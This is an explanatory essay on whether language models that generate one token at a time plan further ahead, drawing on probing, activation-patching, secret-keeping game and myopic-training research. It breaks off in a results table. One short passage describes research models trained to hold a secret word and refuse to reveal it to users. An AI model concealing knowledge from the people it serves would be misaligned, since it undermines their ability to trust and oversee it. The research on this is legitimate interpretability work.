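# Whether language models that write one token at a time think only one token ahead

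## The slogan and the inference drawn from it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which generate text one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of a word. Admirers and critics alike call these models "next-token predictors". Many people go on to infer that a model which writes one token at a time also thinks only one token ahead, with nothing inside it that concerns the rest of the sentence. This inference confuses how much text the model produces at each step with how far ahead its computation reaches. Anyone can observe that the model produces one token per step, but finding out how far ahead it computes takes experiments on the inside of the network.

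### How a model produces a sentence

Suppose a user types "The capital of Texas" and the model adds "is Austin". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

The network first turns each of the four tokens into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. At "Texas", the hidden state at first represents little more than the word itself. Some layers later, it can also carry information about the surrounding phrase, such as that it is about a capital.

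That information arrives through attention. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at every position. It compares the query at "Texas" with the keys at "The", "capital", "of" and "Texas" itself, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to blend the values into the state at "Texas". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at "capital" can draw on "The" but not on "Texas". Each layer also contains a small feedforward network that processes each position separately.

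After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score z for every token v in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

P(v | The capital of Texas) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the result is the next-token distribution. A forward pass is one run through the model's layers to produce that distribution. USC's *Exercise* (2026), a classroom handout, has students compare these distributions in TinyLlama, a small open model. One candidate should dominate after "The capital of France is", while the probability spreads over several reasonable continuations after "The most important thing about education is".

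The software around the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "is", it appends that to the text and starts another forward pass, in which "Austin" should rank high. The loop continues until the model emits a special token that marks the end. Course notes from Notre Dame (2023) call the random version ancestral sampling. They also point out that the model directly produces distributions only over next words, not over whole answers. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying the probabilities of each successive word gives the probability of the whole answer.

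The second pass can reuse work from the first. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a word doesn't change the results at the positions before it, and the software keeps their keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache. When the model processes "is", attention in every layer uses the keys and values stored for "Texas". The next step therefore receives many intermediate results as well as the word "is", although anyone with the same text and network could recompute them.

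### Output granularity and computational horizon

Output granularity is how much text a model outputs at each step of generation, normally one token. Computational horizon is how far beyond the next token the model's internal representations extend, counting only those it uses in its computation.

Suppose the model has just processed "Texas" and is about to write "is". If its hidden states carry only the information needed to choose "is", the horizon is zero. If they also already contain "Austin", and the model uses that to write the city's name one step later, the horizon extends at least one token beyond the next. A person watching the screen would see the same words appear at the same pace in both cases.

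Some systems do have a horizon of zero. A table of how often each English word follows another can generate text using the loop described above, and it contains information only about the next word. The open question is whether large language models are limited in the same way.

### From the slogan to the conclusion

Written out, the inference is short:

1. A language model emits one token at a time.
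2. Its developers trained it to predict the next token.
3. Therefore it thinks only one token ahead.

The inference appears in casual and expert versions. The blog post *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models* began with a friend's question: if the models can plan only one word at a time, why don't they paint themselves into corners? The USC handout lets students swap a word in a generated sentence and see how the model continues from there, and it concludes that coherence is "an effect of chaining, not evidence of a plan". But the students' tool displays only probabilities and sampled words, not what happens in the model's intermediate layers, so it cannot show whether there was a plan.

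Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expressed this view in a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He said that people do most of their thinking at a level more abstract than French or English, and that "we plan our answer before we produce it". Language models, he said, "just produce one word after the other", as a distracted person does when answering an easy question. Fridman objected that a system producing single tokens could still say something profound if its model of the world were good enough. LeCun replied that this assumes the system has such a model, and he doubted that one could be learned by predicting words, because language carries too little information.

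With that reply, LeCun's case rests on what the network contains, as it should, and no longer on the one-token step. He still held this position in April 2026, when Brown University (2026) reported that he tied planning to world models, which are systems that predict how an imagined action would change the state of the world.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also writes for *The New Yorker*, argued in 2024 that "static and feedforward" models will never be able to simulate the future, whatever their size. He cited two tasks that he said require such a simulation, both of which researchers had given to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. One was to change one number on the left of 7*4 + 8*8 = 92 so that the sum came to 106. The answer is to replace the 4 with a 6, but GPT-4 got it wrong. The other was to write a sensible poem whose last line was the first line in reverse. GPT-4 began with "I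 heard his voice across the crowd" and ended with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". A reader commented on the post, correctly, that only the production of a single token is feedforward, since every token goes back into the input. The poem is still decent evidence that GPT-4 did not look ahead on that occasion, because nothing in its first line prepared for the reversal, but it is poor evidence about what every model of this type must do.

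A more careful argument for the conclusion appeals to memory instead of the slogan. The post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* states the argument's main premise, which is that there is no hidden "mind state", only a function from past tokens to probabilities for the next one, and that any strategies arise within that computation and "are cleared at each step". A reader could easily infer that a plan for the end of the sentence can be stored only in the words already written.

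Part of this is correct. Nothing passes between steps that the text and the network do not jointly determine. But the key-value cache preserves the intermediate results, and if the software threw the cache away, the next pass would compute the same results again from the same text. A hidden state can also be a function of past words and still concern future ones. "The capital of Texas" is quite enough to determine a state that contains "Austin". (How much a network can work out in a single pass is a separate and harder constraint.)

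### The missing step

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that whatever a model computes at a given step concerns only the token it emits at that step. Neither of the stated premises implies this.

Writing one token at a time doesn't imply thinking only one token ahead. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger Boris the Brave (2026) calls the usual framing "misleading and inaccurate" and compares a model to a driver. A driver makes one turn at a time but usually picks a destination and a route before setting off, so an observer who sees only the turns misses most of the thinking. The comparison shows that it is possible to act in small steps while planning far ahead. It doesn't show whether language models do anything similar, and Boris the Brave turns to research on model internals for that question.

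The training objective looks more relevant, because it shapes everything inside the network. In the basic form of training, the model receives real text, and its loss at each position is −log P(next token | text so far). After "The capital of Texas", that loss depends only on the probability the model gave to "is". The probability of "Austin" counts toward the loss at the next position. A reader could easily conclude from this that the network's computation at "Texas" serves only to predict "is".

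Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls this inference "a confusion of levels". Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. Likewise, he writes of an AI, "the inside of its thoughts doesn't look like next-token prediction". He cites research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how the model predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents the relevant quantities as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates the curves to compare them.

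The example supports Alexander's point about levels, but it is weaker evidence about the horizon than it may seem. The line break is itself the next token, so all that geometry could serve a horizon of zero. His argument does remove the objective as a reason to conclude that models think only one token ahead, though the objective may still influence how far ahead they compute. Because of that possible influence, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on treating generation and training separately in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, where they report a growing belief that next-token predictors are merely impressive "improv" artists. Trouble executing a plan token by token differs from failure to learn one, and they built a task in which the failure to learn occurs.

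Much of the public argument over the slogan concerns questions other than whether models think ahead. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that models work by "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), answered that this describes only the first stage of training. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model that had been through only that stage, and it continued with invented history. Today's chatbots answer the question because their developers also trained them on instructions and rewarded good responses. A commenter replied that the later training only changes the probabilities of different tokens and that the model still predicts tokens.

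Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but does not fully describe the systems people use. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model trained for baseball questions and another for baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is so bad at baking advice.

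These objections to the word "just" are fair, but they don't settle how far ahead a model computes. A chatbot with tools and years of refinement could compute only one token ahead, and a model that has only been pretrained could compute twenty. Even Murray Shanahan, whom critics cite for the slogan, has backed away from its reductive use. He had called next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what these models do, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) he wished he had written that intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it.

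Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, conclude that "armchair speculation alone" will not reveal what models represent about the sentences they produce. Expert intuition can also be wrong. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude writes rhymes and "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", but found that it did (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

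### What would count as thinking ahead

An experiment needs a sharper target than "thinking ahead", a phrase that covers at least three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that information about later text is present inside the model. Researchers can test for it with a probe, a small separate model trained to read information out of hidden states. If a probe can recover "Austin" from the states at "Texas", the information is there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, do not count this as planning. They give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Probes also sometimes recover information that the network never uses.

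Forward planning adds a causal requirement. In Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model that has received n tokens must hold a representation of some token or concept t, and that representation must cause the model to output t at position n + k, with k greater than 1. In "The capital of Texas", n = 4. "Is" will occupy position 5 and "Austin" position 6, so k = 2. To test for planning, researchers can delete the "Austin" representation at "Texas" and let the model continue. If "Austin" then fails to appear, the representation meets the causal requirement. One such result is enough to refute the claim that a model never computes past its next token. Hanna and Ameisen accept that language models may well plan in this sense.

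Backward planning also requires the same representation to shape the words in between, so that they lead up to t. In the Texas sentence, the only word in between is "is". A writer who had never heard of Austin would still continue "The capital of Texas" with "is", and a model can presumably do the same. Deleting the representation of "Austin" would therefore change the city but not the verb. The model would have retrieved a fact early and used it only later, to name the city. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when both conditions hold.

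Another sentence illustrates the extra condition. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" first, and "an" is correct only because "accountant" follows it. If deleting the model's representation of "accountant" makes it less likely to write "an", then that representation influenced the choice of "an" before "accountant" was written.

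## What one-token output and sampling leave open

Whether a real model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming depends on its internals, and Hanna and Ameisen have tested this on open models. Neither the output alone nor the fact that it arrives one token at a time is enough to settle the question.

### Any distribution over texts fits the format

Take a text of T tokens, x1 to xT, and write x<t for all the tokens before position t. The chain rule of probability says:

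p(x1, …, xT) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × … × p(xT | x<T) = ∏ p(xt | x<t)

This identity holds for every probability distribution over texts, whatever process produced it. Suppose a machine composes a complete letter, revises it for an hour and only then releases it. A sampler can imitate the machine one token at a time. The probability it needs for "Sir" after "Dear" is the total probability of the machine's letters that begin "Dear Sir", divided by the total for those that begin "Dear". If the sampler chooses every token using probabilities calculated this way, it will produce the same letters as the machine, equally often.

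Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't rule out any distribution over texts, including those that only a careful planner would be likely to produce. *Thinking into the Future* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to look ahead, stresses that going from the first word to the last is only one way to factorize the distribution. Another would start from the last word and work backwards.

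Some invented numbers show what this means for a single step. After "Someone who handles financial records is", suppose the correct continuations are "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "a bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "a clerk" with 0.1. The article has to come first, and its probability is a sum over the words w that could follow it:

P(an) = Σ_w P(an, w) = P(an accountant) = 0.7

P(a) = P(a bookkeeper) + P(a clerk) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

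So the correct next-token distribution depends on the nouns, although no noun is written at this step. If the sampler draws "an", the next word is certain to be "accountant". If it draws "a", the next word is "bookkeeper" with probability 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 or "clerk" with probability 1/3. The probability of "a bookkeeper" is therefore 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, which matches the original value.

A model can give "an" the correct probability of 0.7 without considering the nouns that might follow. Suppose someone collected a hundred sentences with this beginning, found "an" in 70 of them and "a" in 30, and stored those two numbers in one row of a table. Two more rows could hold the nouns that follow "an" and "a", with their frequencies. A program that read one row per step would reproduce the whole distribution, yet its horizon at the first step would be zero, because the first row contains no nouns. A different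 program could work out the probabilities of all three nouns first and add up the ones that take "an". Both programs would write one token at a time with the same probabilities, so no number of samples could show which program produced them or whether it looked ahead.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a table would need about 10^94 rows to cover every possible text of 20 tokens. A language model has far fewer parameters, and working out the noun early may be an efficient way to get the article right. But rules about which articles tend to follow which phrases could also get it right much of the time.

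### The value of the future inside a next-token score

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the dependence on later words. An energy-based model assigns one score R to a complete response and makes the response's probability proportional to exp(R). Because the score covers the whole response, lookahead is built in. But turning scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible response.

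The paper shows how to convert this kind of model into a next-token model with identical output. Let s be the text so far and y a candidate for the next token. Split R into local rewards r(s, y), one for each token. The next-token score q must then be:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y), where V(s) = log Σ_j exp q(s, j)

V is a value for everything that could still follow. If y ends the response, V drops out of the equation. Reinforcement learning uses the same equation, called the soft Bellman equation, to work out what an action is worth when its rewards come later.

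In the example, suppose the articles earn no reward (r = 0) and each noun earns the logarithm of its probability. After "an", the only possible continuation is "accountant", so V = log 0.7 = −0.36. After "a", there are two, so V = log(0.2 + 0.1) = −1.20. Because r = 0, these values are the scores of "an" and "a", and the preference for "an" comes entirely from V. Exponentiating the scores gives back the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

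Blondel and colleagues conclude that a next-token model "inherently has the ability to look ahead", provided that it can learn q. They also prove that training on next tokens and training on whole responses have the same best possible result. In experiments with synthetic languages small enough to compute every sum exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss. On their account, planning failures like those that Bachmann and Nagarajan report would come from the difficulty of reaching this minimum, not from the next-token objective.

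The proviso is a large one because the proofs treat q as an unlimited table with an entry for every context. For response length T and vocabulary size V, the explicit conversion takes on the order of V^T steps, so no real network performs it. A trained model would have to both process the past text and approximate the value of all possible futures from it alone, which the paper lists among its limitations.

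A more basic reason for caution is that the equation fixes what the score must equal, whatever produces it. The table of article counts satisfies it too. Its 0.7 for "an" contains the value of "accountant", although nobody calculated that value by considering accountants. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) start from the next-token probability written as a sum over whole responses, and infer that a model should maintain awareness of all the continuations it is implicitly planning for. The mathematics doesn't support that inference, because their starting point is also true of the table.

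### What a random draw does to a plan

Sampling happens only after the network has finished its forward pass. At "is", the hidden states could represent all three professions, with "accountant" as the most likely, but they can't represent which article the sampler will draw. If it draws "a", the next pass takes "a" as input, and any preparation for "accountant" is wasted. A plan in a model that samples is therefore a set of weighted options that narrows as the text grows. If the software always picks the most probable token (a setting called temperature zero), the prompt alone determines the whole continuation, and a plan can be as definite as the network can make it.

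The network and the text together determine the hidden states, so two conversations with identical text up to some point also have identical hidden states up to that point, apart from numerical noise. Any plan or secret those states contain is therefore the same in both conversations.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with Twenty Questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. A person who had chosen an object at the start wouldn't do that. They describe the chatbot as holding a set of possible objects "in superposition", and the set shrinks with every answer. They add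 in a footnote that this shortcoming is easy to fix by having the model write the object down, either in a monologue hidden from the user or in coded form in the visible dialogue.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a cleaner version, in which the user asks the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". The model runs at temperature zero until the user asks for the number, and randomness is turned on only for the final reply. Every run is in the same state when the question arrives, so if one run ends in 7 and another in 4, the difference arose while the model was answering. Consistent answers don't prove that it chose the number earlier, because a model may strongly favour 7 whenever someone asks, without having settled on 7 when it wrote "DONE".

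Experiments on current kinds of model bear this out, although not all of them support their papers' conclusions. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10 and then, in separate trials, asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times each. If a model has picked one number and answers honestly, its ten "yes" rates must add up to 1. Seven of the models answered "no" every time, so their totals were zero. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but that looks like luck, because its total was 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and 0.08 with a range of 1 to 20. Across models, the "yes" answers clustered on 7, which people also tend to pick.

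The team also played a guessing game in which the model had to answer 250 questions about the size, weight or hardness of a hidden object without contradicting itself. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in every game, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5 per cent of its games. Huang and his co-authors blame the contradictions on the model having no object in mind. But most of them must have had some other cause, because GPT-4o still completed only 21 per cent of its games when it was told at each step what the object was, and 27.5 per cent when it was also given the correct rankings of all the objects.

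*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) states this point as a theorem about chatbots that see only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows "ca_" and both "cat" and "car" are still possible. If the user guesses "t", the chatbot must say yes if the word is "cat" and no if the word is "car". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the chatbot's probabilities for yes and no are also the same, and they can't be right for both words.

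To test this, the researchers had four open models host Hangman for four turns, then split each game into branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the board. A game counted as consistent only if the model confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the alternatives. When the models could see only the public conversation, they were consistent in 2 to 12 per cent of 50 games each. When the software preserved their private written reasoning from turn to turn, the figure rose to between 82 and 98 per cent. Standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn.

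The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. Its proof assumes that either word might be the secret. A model that used "jazz" in every game could stick to that word without revealing it, because the choice would be stored in its weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to have a fixed secret word. One, whose word was "gold", gave hints about wedding rings and electronics and had been trained to refuse when users demanded the answer. But a model without private notes cannot make a fresh choice in one conversation and keep that choice out of the text.

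### Where a plan can be kept

Huang and colleagues infer from their results that language models are "reactive post-hoc solvers rather than proactive planners". This is an experimental version of the objection from memory. If a model can't retain a number from one message to the next, it seems to have nowhere to store a plan.

But a model can plan without making a hidden choice. For the accountant sentence, it needs only a representation, computed from the prompt, of which professions are likely. Every run can compute the same representation, and the key-value cache keeps it available to later steps. A number picked at random can't be worked out this way because, apart from habit, nothing in "think of a number" favours 4 over 6. The guessing games test content that the text doesn't determine, whereas most of what a writer would want to plan, such as the point of a paragraph or the end of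 a rhyme, depends heavily on the text so far.

Attention can preserve a plan in more than one way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, find that Gemma-3-27B relies on rhyme information stored at the line break, while the other models they tested go back to the rhyming word itself. A network can work something out again from the text instead of storing it, if it has enough layers to do so in time. A chess program that erased its memory after every move and analysed each new position from scratch would still be looking ahead.

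### Later moves inside a chess network

Something close to that program exists. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and studied the network alone. The network takes in one board position and, in one forward pass through 15 layers, outputs probabilities for the next move. It has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, yet plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Like a language model, it is a transformer, but its "tokens" are the 64 squares of the board, and each square can attend to all the others.

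The team started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. They removed those that a weaker network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve them, and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela only has to output the knight move. The question is whether the rook move already influences that choice.

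To find out, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different input. They altered each position slightly, such as by moving or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original position, replacing one square's hidden state at one layer with that square's hidden state from the altered position. At layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

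They also found an attention head, one of 24 parallel units in its layer, that often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to the landing square of the first. Setting the attention value for that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such values, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe trained on the hidden states identified the follow-up move correctly 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela uses the later move to choose the current one.

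Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extends the finding to board states up to seven moves ahead and reports that the network considers more than one line of play, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles where the look-ahead doesn't carry through to Leela's answer, and attributes this to learned habits that override it. A bad move from a chess network, or a bad line of verse from a chatbot, is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't look ahead.

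Leela outputs one move but looks at least two further moves ahead, so a network that produces one step at a time can think further than that step. This doesn't establish whether language models do the same. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, which may be more useful in chess than in prose. Leela's training also encouraged look-ahead in an unusual way, because Leela learned to imitate the results of an earlier engine's explicit search, whereas a language model learns from finished text. How far ordinary text can encourage look-ahead depends on how errors on later tokens affect earlier computation.

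### Speakers, and larger steps without foresight

People also speak one word at a time, but how far they plan ahead varies. In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) had participants say the answers to addition problems, in some cases at the end of a sentence such as "The answer is fifty-eight". Harder problems delayed the first word, even though a speaker planning one word ahead could have said "The answer is" at once and done the arithmetic while speaking. Once people had started, the difficulty made little difference to how long the sentence took. In a second experiment, with a deadline, people started sooner, and harder problems also made the sentence itself take longer, which suggests that they were still adding while they spoke. LeCun's remark that people plan an answer before they produce it is therefore true of the unhurried speakers but only partly true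 of those under time pressure.

Engineers can also build a model to look further ahead while it still writes one token at a time. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) presents a language model that processes possible continuations of the text before it assigns probabilities to the next token. It outperformed larger ordinary transformers on several tasks, although according to the paper, the extra computation may have helped more than the continuations did on some of them.

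Conversely, it is easy to build a program with an output granularity of four words and a horizon of zero. The program draws four words in sequence from a table of which English words follow which, then prints all four together.

Choosing several words at once can even make them fit together less well. Suppose a program fills the two slots after "Someone who handles financial records is" simultaneously, drawing the article and the noun independently from the probabilities used earlier. Each slot has the correct probabilities on its own, but "a accountant" has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, "an bookkeeper" 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and "an clerk" 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so 42 per cent of the program's sentences will have the wrong article. A program that wrote the article first and took it into account when choosing the noun would avoid these mistakes.

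## How errors on later tokens shape earlier computation

The loss at each position measures only how well the model predicts the next token, but training reduces the total loss over all positions, and each prediction uses hidden states from earlier positions. An error on a late token can therefore change what the network learns to compute at an early one. The pseudonymous writer janus made this argument informally in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023). Wu, Morris and Levine stated it mathematically in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) and measured the size of the effect.

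### The gradient as a double sum

Take the three-token text "Austin is in", and suppose the next word in the training data is "Texas". The network makes three predictions: "is" at position 1, "in" at position 2 and "Texas" at position 3. Each has a loss ℓ = −log P(correct token), and training reduces the sum:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃

The network uses the same parameters θ at every position. To trace where each training signal comes from, Wu and colleagues pretend that every position has its own copy: θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The prediction of "is" uses only θ₁. The prediction of "in" uses θ₂, but it also attends to the hidden states at "Austin", which θ₁ produced. The prediction of "Texas" depends on all three copies:

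L = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + ℓ₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃)

A gradient, written ∇, gives the rate at which a loss changes as each parameter changes. Training uses it to move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For this text the gradients fill half of a grid:

| | Error on "is" | Error on "in" | Error on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at "Austin" | ∇₁ℓ₁ | ∇₁ℓ₂ | ∇₁ℓ₃ |
| Computation at "is" | 0 | ∇₂ℓ₂ | ∇₂ℓ₃ |
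| Computation at "in" | 0 | 0 | ∇₃ℓ₃ |

The zeros are there because nothing computed at a later position can affect an earlier prediction. Since the three copies are really one set of parameters, the full gradient is the sum of the six remaining terms. For a text with n positions, it is:

∇L = Σ_{i=1}^{n} Σ_{j=i}^{n} ∇ᵢℓⱼ

Here i is the position of the computation and j is the position of the error. The terms with i = j adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with i < j adjust it to improve a later prediction, whether or not this helps with the next token.

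Here is an example, with invented numbers, of the effect of ∇₁ℓ₃, the term in the top right corner. Suppose the network starts storing the name of the state when it reads "Austin". Two positions later it can use the name, and the probability it gives to "Texas" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers ℓ₃ by log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. But storing the name takes up room in the hidden state, and the probability of "is" falls from 0.40 to 0.38, which raises ℓ₁ by log(0.40/0.38) = 0.05. The total loss falls by 0.54, so training favours the change even though it makes the next-token prediction at "Austin" slightly worse.

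A sacrifice like this happens only when capacity is limited. In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld describes a toy model that builds one internal representation of its input and uses it for two predictions in turn. If the representation is too small to serve both perfectly, training will produce a compromise between them.

For a text with 64 positions, only 64 of the 2,080 terms in the double sum have i = j, the terms for predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues measured the gradient from these terms and from the rest in Pythia-410M, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Despite having far fewer terms, the i = j part was consistently larger than the rest combined.

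The decomposition also applies after pretraining. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) uses a version of it for fine-tuning on example responses and for training on pairs of better and worse responses.

In pretraining, the double sum rewards the model for preparing for later words, but not for choosing words to influence what comes next. The model always receives the real text, whatever it predicted (a procedure called teacher forcing), so it can't reduce its later losses by steering the text towards something easy to predict. As a commenter on janus's post pointed out, this changes with reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used for its reasoning model o1, where the tokens the model writes become part of its input.

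### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier research found that hidden states contain some information about later tokens. Wu and colleagues propose two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes features at one position because they will help at later positions, even though they don't help predict the next token. Storing "Texas" at "Austin" would be an example. Breadcrumbs are features the network computes to predict the next token that also happen to be useful later. At "Austin", the network might encode that the word names a city because this helps predict "is", and the same information might later help predict a state's name after "in".

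A model can look ahead even if it has only breadcrumbs and no pre-caching. After "Someone who handles financial records is", working out "accountant" helps the model choose "an", so training reinforces that computation even through the terms with i = j. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs explain why a network computes something early, but neither determines how far ahead it looks.

To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained networks without the terms where i < j, a method they call myopic training. Each position can still attend to all earlier ones and use whatever information they contain. But the gradient calculation treats the earlier hidden states as fixed numbers, so the gradient from an error on "Texas" doesn't flow back through the computation at "Austin". Training therefore doesn't adjust the earlier computation to make it more useful for predicting later tokens.

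The paper proves that myopic training reaches parameters that are optimal for the current prediction, given a fixed past. The proof assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, but the losses of real networks aren't convex. The theorem therefore explains the idea behind the method but doesn't guarantee the outcome for language models.

The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic network can reach minus the lowest loss that an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture can reach. It measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss for a particular architecture and dataset. In practice, researchers estimate it by training one network each way and subtracting their losses.

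A small gap could mean that pre-caching does little good and little harm, or that it helps later predictions a lot but hurts next-token predictions almost as much. The local myopia bonus helps distinguish these cases. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues froze an ordinarily trained model and trained a second network of the same design, which read the frozen model's hidden states for all earlier positions. Because the frozen model supplies those states, the second network can use all its capacity to predict the next token. The bonus is how much lower the second network's loss is than the frozen model's, and it measures how much accuracy on the next token the ordinary model loses by pre-caching for later ones.

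### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which a network would struggle without pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a signal that determines which of two outputs is correct:

- with probability p, yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)
- otherwise, yₙ = xₙ

The sine of the current input never appears in the current output, so computing it at position n can help only at the next ten positions. The networks had two layers, so one that pre-caches can compute one sine per position in its first layer, then collect and add ten of them in its second. Without pre-caching, a network has to gather ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder for a network of that size.

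| p | Chance that no later output needs a given sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable. A program that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sums, while the ordinary networks came close to solving them. Probes found the sine of the current input in the ordinary networks' hidden states after the first layer, and the sines of the previous ten inputs only after the second, as expected if the networks were pre-caching. The top row is the most striking because the ordinary network learned to compute the sine even though later outputs would need it only one time in ten.

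Multiplication, a less artificial task, gave a similar result. The researchers trained networks with GPT-2's design to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Accuracy on products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number was 99 per cent with ordinary training and 26 per cent with myopic training.

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether a network could use meaningless tokens as extra time to compute. They had networks multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the longer padding raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 99 per cent but lowered the myopic network's from 39 to 5 per cent. Predicting another padding zero takes almost no computation, so the ordinary network's improvement suggests that it used those positions to work on the product. Wu and colleagues attribute the myopic network's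 decline to the longer input, which makes the relevant digits harder to find.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

These tasks show that next-token training can produce pre-caching when the data require it. To test whether ordinary prose requires it, Wu and colleagues trained versions of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token sequences from a reading-comprehension dataset.

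| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Local myopic model, reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| Model that cannot see the past | 5.33 |

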